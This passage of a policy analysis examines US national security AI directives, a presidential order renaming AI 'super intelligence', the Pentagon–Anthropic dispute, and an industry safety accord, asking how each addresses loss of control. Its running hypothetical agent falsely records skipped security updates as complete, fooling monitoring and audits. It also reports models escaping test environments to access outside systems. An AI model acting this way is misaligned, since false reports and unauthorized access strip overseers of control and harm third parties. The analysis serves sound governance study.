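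The White House's *Fact Sheet* blamed NSM-25 for "ideological mandates" and for dependence on single vendors. The second complaint is hard to reconcile with NSM-25 itself, which directed a working group to recommend purchasing rules that would give the government "access to a wide range of AI systems" and keep the market competitive.

The biggest change for loss-of-control risk is in testing. NSPM-11 is not addressed to the commerce secretary and does not mention NIST or CAISI. When it replaced NSM-25, CAISI lost its presidential instruction to assess system autonomy and its duty to report to the president on how well its tests worked. CAISI kept its voluntary agreements and the mission Lutnick announced in 2025. Agencies must still test the AI they adopt, but NSPM-11 does not direct anyone to examine a company's model for dangers to the wider public.

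Commentators disagreed about how much had changed overall. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a decisive shift in priority from cautious governance to speed. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank, contains separate assessments by Nguyen and Michael Horowitz. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, found more continuity than change in the policies themselves. He thought the emphasis on human accountability was consistent with NSM-25 and with what experts from both parties had long argued, but he questioned whether anyone would trust the Trump White House to follow its own rules.

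Klare read both June directives as more cautious than Trump's earlier policy, citing the provisions on testing, surveillance and contractors. That reading is plausible relative to the administration's 2025 orders. But NSM-25 had already required testing, and NSPM-11 gave agencies far fewer specific safeguards to apply than NSM-25 had.

### "Reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable"

Section 2(c) of NSPM-11 requires national security agencies to ensure that all the AI they adopt has these four qualities by design. The memorandum defines each of them:

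- Reliability is the ability to perform as required, "without failure, under given conditions".
- Robustness is the ability to keep up a level of performance in varied circumstances, including ones the system was not intended for.
- Steerability is the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues "a given set of objectives".
- Controllability is the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and "take corrective action as needed".

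The operators of the network agent that puts off security updates and records them as complete might call it reliable, because the network never goes down, and robust, because the network stays up through storms and power cuts. The agent is not steerable, at least until somebody finds a way to make it pursue security as well as uptime. Its controllability is doubtful because, although the operators can take the corrective action of switching it off, its false records keep their monitoring from revealing the problem, so they see no reason to do so.

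Reliability and robustness are mainly protections against accidents. Whether steerability and controllability also protect against misalignment is harder to decide.

The wording gives good reason to think so. A system that cannot be made to pursue its operators' objectives is very close to what researchers call misaligned, and controllability is nearly the opposite of loss of control. Neither definition requires malicious use or a malfunction. Since reliability already covers failure, steerability would add little if it meant only that a system works properly.

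The requirement also applies to "all AI technologies adopted", and NSPM-11 allows agencies to develop their own AI. The requirement therefore can't be only about suppliers, since a system that an intelligence agency builds and runs itself must also be steerable and controllable.

Section 5(d) directs agencies to "prioritize" research on technologies that enable the four qualities. This is arguably firmer than the research clause in NSM-25, which applied only "as appropriate". Research on steerability would naturally include ways to change a model's goals, either by further training or by adjusting its internal activity as it runs.

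Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, interpreted the standard similarly. He wrote in his CFR assessment that AI must be "controllable when it drifts", which in practice requires agencies to monitor a system while it runs and be able to cut it off the moment it goes wrong. A system can drift without anyone intending it. Klare also reported that "rogue behavior" by advanced models, which got around guardrails set by their programmers, was one reason the administration had reconsidered its approach. If so, officials had a reason to write such a requirement, though neither directive mentions this behavior.

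NSM-11 describes its purpose at some length without mentioning any danger from AI systems themselves. In section 1, Trump criticizes bureaucracy, dependence on single vendors, and rivals who use AI with little regard for human oversight. Like NSM-25, NSM-11 does not use the words "misalignment", "loss of control" or "deception". It also omits "safety", which NSM-25 used often.

The military context suggests a concern with obedience. NSPM-11 defines the chain of command as the succession of people through whom "authority, direction, and control" pass, and it calls for the new weapons directive to promote AI systems that "respect the chain of command". Nguyen explained "steerable" as steerable to the commander's intent. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse to select targets, and the model refuses an officer's order to select one. The officer would call it unsteerable, but the model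 is doing what its developer wanted, and the problem is that the developer and the officer disagree about what it should do.

The testing provisions are the best evidence for this narrower interpretation. Section 2(c) orders testing to ensure "confidentiality, integrity, reliability, availability, and interoperability". Of the four qualities, only reliability is on that list. The strategy on AI risk similarly emphasizes confidentiality, integrity and availability, the traditional goals of computer security. Agencies must make their AI steerable and controllable, but the public text does not specifically order them to test whether it is.

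The memorandum also defines "AI incident response" as dealing with degraded performance or lost data, including from "technical malfunctions and adversarial attacks". The two named causes are accidents and misuse. An agent that performed well while pursuing the wrong aim would not clearly count as an incident, although "including" leaves room for other causes. The public text never uses the term outside its definition, so the term may have been meant for the classified annex.

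The two interpretations overlap. An AI system that ignores an order breaks the chain of command whether its developer trained it to refuse or it learned an unwanted aim by accident, so a drafter who cared only about obedience would still have written a rule that covers misalignment. It seems most likely that the drafters were thinking mainly about commanders and suppliers, and chose words broad enough to include a misaligned system.

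NSPM-11 covers only AI that national security agencies adopt, so a model that escaped from a company's computers before any agency bought it would not violate the memorandum. Steerability also does not protect against misuse, because a perfectly steerable system will pursue the objectives of an official who wants to abuse it.

### Suppliers and the off switch

The sentence after the four qualities requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can, without the government's knowledge and approval, "prevent use of, disable or degrade, or materially modify" an AI system that personnel depend on. Agencies can do this "through contractual clauses or other means".

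The memorandum does not make entirely clear what approval would allow. The words about approval come directly after "materially modify", so they could apply only to modifications. On that reading, a company would be forbidden to have the ability to disable a system even with approval. The White House fact sheet applies the exception to disabling and degrading too, which is more practical.

The rule covers what suppliers are able to do, so a company could break it without interfering with a system. A company that runs a model on its own servers would find this hard to avoid, because it can turn the servers off. A contract could forbid the company to do so, but an agency would probably have to run the model on computers it controls to remove the ability altogether.

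Such a rule makes sense because a military unit could be in danger if its software stopped working during a battle, and a hacker who broke into the supplier might be able to use the same switch. The rule against secret changes should also help with testing, since an agency's results might no longer be valid if the supplier later replaced the model.

The same rule could remove a safeguard against loss of control. A developer usually knows a model better than its customers do, and might be the first to discover that it deceives its operators. If a company found such a flaw in a model already running a military network, but an agency had removed the company's access, the company could only warn officials and wait for them to act. Officials could still shut the model down themselves, but NSPM-11 sets no procedure or deadline for responding to a supplier's warning.

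NSPM-11 requires the defense secretary, the intelligence director and other agency heads, as far as the law permits, to end contracts with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with the policies in section 2. The requirement also covers work these companies do as subcontractors. Agencies can grant exceptions of up to a year, for example to test a company's models or share intelligence about threats, and must report each one to the White House within 30 days.

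Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, described the penalty as aimed at companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. Section 2 is broader because it also requires AI to be controllable, so an agency could in principle drop a company that kept supplying models that resisted correction. The section is also less clear than the briefing about limits on use. It does not expressly forbid a company to negotiate such limits, but it does forbid the ability to prevent use, which fits a remote off switch better than a contract term.

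### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A dispute over limits on use was nonetheless the obvious background to the penalty. In negotiations in February 2026, Anthropic insisted that the Pentagon not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon wanted to use them for "all lawful purposes". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, and the department turned to other vendors, according to Klare and Nguyen. Many federal agencies kept using Claude in some form.

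In the dispute, Nguyen separated the question of who controls a system once an agency is using it from the question of what the agency may lawfully do with it. The clause about disabling systems settles the first question in the government's favor. On the second, NSPM-11 bans unlawful surveillance and leaves autonomous weapons to the revised directive, but it does not settle who decides what is lawful. Nguyen thought Congress should decide. Horowitz asked how the United States would benefit from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company.

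On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. A month earlier, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the September ruling, which still stood in mid-November.

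The argument that the majority accepted and the clause in NSPM-11 both treat a developer's power over a model as something that could be turned against the government. A company might indeed disable a system to win an argument, or an employee might be working for a foreign state. But developers also use retraining, monitoring and updates to correct a model that has learned an aim nobody wanted. The government can reasonably insist on controlling its own weapons, but it then needs its own staff who can do this work, and NSPM-11's orders on hiring and research are only a start toward that.

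The dispute also makes it less likely that "controllable" refers mainly to runaway AI. The Pentagon and Anthropic both wanted people to remain in control of AI systems, but they disagreed about which people, and about how many decisions those people should leave to AI in weapons. Anthropic's proposed limit on autonomous weapons might have reduced the risk of losing control of one, while the Pentagon's position relied on military rules such as Directive 3000.09 to manage that risk.

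Caleb Withers of CNAS thought the designation would also affect the supposedly voluntary program under Executive Order 14409, because developers would consider what the government could do to a company that refused a request.

### Which protections survived

The framework's nine bans, list of high-impact uses and minimum safeguards all lapsed on 5 June 2026. EPIC criticized NSPM-11 for telling agencies to respect rights without explaining how. This was a fair criticism of the memorandum itself, but section 3(c) ordered a new governance policy within 90 days, which was meant to resemble the budget office's rules for other federal AI.

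The status of the guidance that individual departments had to write under NSM-25 is less clear. "Associated guidance" could include it, in which case it lapsed too. But NSPM-11 directs agency heads to update their "relevant policies and guidance" after the new rules come out, which suggests that some existing documents remained in force until then.

Several of the bans had partly repeated existing law. The *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* prohibited agencies from "unlawfully" suppressing speech or disadvantaging people by race or religion, and those acts are still unlawful. NSPM-11 adds its own bans on censorship and unlawful surveillance. The laws of war still apply to estimates of civilian casualties, but the specific requirements for rigorous testing of the AI and oversight by trained staff are gone.

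Other bans had gone at least partly beyond existing law, and NSPM-11 has no equivalent for them. They include the limits on inferring people's emotions or politics from biometric data, the rule that AI must not make the final decision on someone's immigration status, and the duty to warn readers when an intelligence report rests solely on AI. An agency might still refrain from these uses for other reasons, such as a court order or its own policy.

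EPIC also objected to NSPM-11's reference to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because constitutional protections extend to noncitizens in the United States as well. EPIC pointed out that a presidential memorandum cannot take those rights away. The same paragraph of NSPM-11 requires AI use to be consistent with the Constitution, and that requirement should cover everyone the Constitution protects. But the phrase "American citizens" could still influence which harms an agency looks for.

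Human control of nuclear weapons lost its most specific protection. NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear weapons, so the ban on using AI to remove a human "in the loop" ended with the framework. These are the main public commitments that remain:

| Commitment | Legal force | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Section 1638 of the annual defense act (2024) | Statement of policy in a statute | AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle of human action in carrying out the president's decisions |
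| Biden and Xi's statement in Lima (2024) | Political, not binding | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| NSPM-11, section 2(c) (2026) | Binding on agencies until a president changes it | All AI that national security agencies adopt must be steerable and controllable |

The act is the most durable of the three because a president cannot rescind a statute. None of them clearly replaces the part of the ban on actions critical to "informing" the president, such as interpreting signs of an attack.

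Controllability is also a weaker condition than a human in the loop, because a controllable system can run by itself as long as people can monitor and correct it. Suppose an AI system assessed radar data and sent its conclusions directly to the president's advisers, while an officer watched and could step in. It might well count as controllable under NSPM-11. But if it mistook a satellite launch for an attack, the officer might have only a few minutes to notice. Under the 2024 rule, a person would have had to approve the warning before it reached the advisers.

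## Follow-up policies and the superintelligence order, September to December 2026

NSPM-11 left officials to write most of its rules, with deadlines in September and October 2026. In the same weeks, Trump signed an executive order that renamed AI. He also signed an accord in which six companies promised to monitor their own models. The accord comes closer to describing loss of control than NSM-25 or NSPM-11 did, but it assigns no tasks to government agencies.

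### The rules due under NSPM-11

Officials had to finish five documents by 3 October, but it is unclear whether most of them are done. For each document, the last column of the table gives one sign that its drafters considered AI systems acting against their operators.

| Document | Due | Public by early December? | Possible sign of concern about loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance policy for AI in national security systems | 3 September | Unclear | A duty to check that operators can shut a system down |
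| Classified annex | 3 September | No, because it is secret | Nothing the public could see |
| Revised Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | 3 September | No sign of it in a news search | Tests of whether a weapon still obeys when an order conflicts with its objective |
| Joint strategy on AI risk | 3 October | Unclear | Attention to a system's aims as well as to computer security |
| Standard testing methods | 3 October | Unclear | Ways to measure steerability and controllability |

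The lack of news about the directive is weak evidence that the Pentagon missed its deadline, since officials can finish a document without announcing it. In August, for example, the White House completed its testing program for models with advanced hacking skills and kept the text secret.

If the governance policy is late, agencies have had no presidential rules on high-impact AI since 5 June. An AI agent that recommends names for a terrorist watchlist and conceals its errors would then be subject only to its agency's rules and NSPM-11's general requirement that AI be steerable and controllable.

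The Pentagon also has to define "autonomous weapons" more clearly. In July, Tan (2026) observed in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody can agree on what the term means, and argued for updating the department's definitions without starting again. The existing directive uses the term for weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. This excludes an AI system that only recommends targets, even if officers approve nearly everything it recommends. Because the definition concerns what people let a weapon do, a better one would settle which weapons need senior officials' review but would not give the reviewers a reason to ask what a weapon might do against orders.

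### The order that renamed AI

On 29 September, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It tells agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" or "AI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) traces the idea to Trump's speech at the UN General Assembly a week earlier, where he argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. Trump then polled his followers on social media, and 65% of more than 50,000 votes favored "super intelligence" over "superior intelligence".

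The order uses "superintelligence" much more broadly than researchers usually do. The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that the term covers whatever federal law already calls AI, namely a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "for a given set of human-defined objectives". This definition includes spam filters. Researchers usually reserve the term for a system far more capable than people in almost every field, and much of the writing on loss of control is about such systems.

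That definition fits ordinary software well, but it doesn't account for an aim that nobody chose. The network agent that puts off security updates would still count as SI because its operators gave it an objective. The agent is dangerous because it learned to pursue a different objective, which the definition doesn't describe.

The definition may change. Trump gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new one for Congress, and it is unclear whether Kratsios has done so. Wiley expected the proposal to build on Kratsios's 23 September speech to the UN Security Council, in which he emphasized economic growth and scientific discovery and argued against new international governance structures that might constrain innovation. He also described American work on testing models, coordinating cybersecurity, and giving law enforcement tools against harmful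 uses of SI. The law enforcement tools address misuse, but testing could cover other risks too, depending on what the testers look for.

None of the directives that Wiley summarized names a danger from AI or orders a test for one. The answer to all three questions about loss of control is therefore no. The order describes no harm that could occur without an ill-intentioned person, mentions no system with unwanted aims, and imposes no duty to look for either. It binds agencies only in their choice of words and does not change existing laws, regulations or contracts.

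The new term will nonetheless complicate the reading of later documents. If a future directive calls for keeping "super intelligence" under human control, the concern might be systems that can outwit their operators, or the term might cover any AI program, including one that sorts photographs. A word search would therefore be even less informative than it was for NSM-25.

### Four layers of control

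Trump and the companies signed their accord, formally titled *Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities*, on the same day as the executive order. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported the two documents as separate. The accord's other signatories were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta.

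Loss of control was part of the background. The summit followed suggestions from technology executives that companies should slow the development of frontier AI or risk losing control, according to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). It sets out four layers of "controls and audits" that each company should have:

1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of models during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They also ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
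2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these groups and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

Lutnick kept the same three risks, cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, in CAISI's mission in 2025 but left out system autonomy. The clauses on alignment and unintended access restore part of what he left out, but as a promise by companies rather than a task for CAISI.

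The clause on unintended access probably reflects recent incidents. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) connected it to disclosures by three of the signers. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organizations' systems without authorization. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents in which models got beyond their test environments. According to *Who Can Say No?* (McKee, 2026), a panel with a UN mandate called the OpenAI incident, in which agents reached a third party's live systems, an early warning of one route to loss of human control.

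Such an incident can have more than one cause. Suppose testers tell a model to break into a practice server, and it breaks into a real company's server instead. If the model mistook the real server for part of the exercise, the break-in was an accident, and better labels on the practice network would have prevented it. If the model correctly identified the boundary but ignored it because its training had rewarded finding the answer by any route, the break-in was a case of misalignment, and better labels would not have prevented it. The accord covers both cases because it asks companies to prevent unintended access whatever the cause.

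### The accord and the three questions

The harm can occur without an ill-intentioned person. The clause is about what models do, and in the incidents behind it, developers were testing their own models. A model that hacks "in unintended ways" might also be following a criminal's instructions, since the developer did not intend that either. Still, the clause is clearer on this point than NSM-25's "autonomously carry out malicious behavior", which left open whose malice the drafters meant.

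The accord is probably concerned with a system's own unwanted aims, though this depends on what it means by "alignment". NSM-25 used forms of "align" only for policies and values that agencies should follow, whereas the accord applies the word to models. In the usual technical sense, monitoring a model's alignment means checking whether it pursues the ends its developers wanted. Some developers use the word more loosely and count a model as aligned if it refuses to help with weapons. The list of areas that follows, which includes hackers and chemical threats, fits the looser sense, but the clause on unintended access and the executives' talk of losing control fit the stricter one.

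The accord fails the last question of the test because it doesn't require any agency to test for the danger or act on it. It creates no new regulatory requirements, and according to Mascellino, Trump told reporters that it was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. The signers accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, but set no date for deciding. NSPM-11 fails the test for almost the opposite reason. Its requirement that agencies use controllable AI is binding but does not clearly refer to runaway systems, which the accord comes much closer to describing.

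The accord improves on the earlier documents in one practical respect, by also covering training. NSM-25's tests and the access program under Executive Order 14409 focused on models that companies were preparing to release.

The audits may be less useful than they sound. Suppose a company uses the network agent on its own servers, and its monitoring software reads the agent's records to check that updates have been installed. If the agent records missing updates as complete, the software raises no alarm. An auditor assessing whether the monitoring is "operating as intended" could run the software on sample records, find that it flags every missing update correctly, and approve it. The auditor would discover the problem only by checking the servers themselves. The four layers don't forbid that check, but it belongs to an investigation of the model rather than an audit of controls.

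### Supporters and critics of the accord

Zuckerberg said the accord aimed to give the public and customers confidence that "the technology works in the way that we intend", and called it a start that the whole industry could agree on. Pichai called the moment "historic and consequential". The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026), which quoted both, noted that the executives disagreed about how serious the risks were. That disagreement may explain the wording, since people can want technology to work as intended whether they worry about extinction or faulty products.

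Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president welcomed the accord as an example of the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. A fair argument for this approach is that developers see a model's behavior during training before anyone else can, and the public knows about the escapes from test environments because companies disclosed them. An agency with few staff would also struggle to watch every training run at six companies.

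Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian think tank the Cato Institute, supported the accord from a similar position. Londono saw it as "in many ways a positive step" and a path toward a standard of self-regulation, but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

A paper by McKee, published ten days after the signing, offers a more demanding standard. It argues that organizations give control away one delegation at a time, until nobody is in a position to say no, rather than AI taking it from people. By this standard, people are in control only if somebody can notice when things go seriously wrong, object, shut the system down and undo what it did, and would face consequences for failing to do so. Losing control by delegation is close to the passive loss of control described earlier.

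McKee proposes three measures: a named person responsible for every consequential decision, including the standing instructions that AI agents carry out; a supervisor with authority to stop the work; and published figures for how long a company takes to build a system and how long to check it. The accord's board committee comes closest to such a supervisor. It must ensure that the company fixes the problems auditors find, but a company could fix a gap in its monitoring while training continues. The four layers do not expressly give the committee, or anyone else, the power to halt a training run.

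The accord also does not address the executives' complaint. McKee recounts that in September the leaders of the largest AI companies said publicly that capabilities were improving too fast and that none of them could slow down alone. An agreement among competitors could in principle solve that problem, because each would know that the others were slowing too. The signers agreed to meet regularly and update their safety standards, but not to slow down.

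McKee's conditions would be hard to meet in full, particularly for a company whose agents make thousands of decisions an hour. But when a company's leaders say they might lose control, a named official with the power to stop a training run is a modest request.
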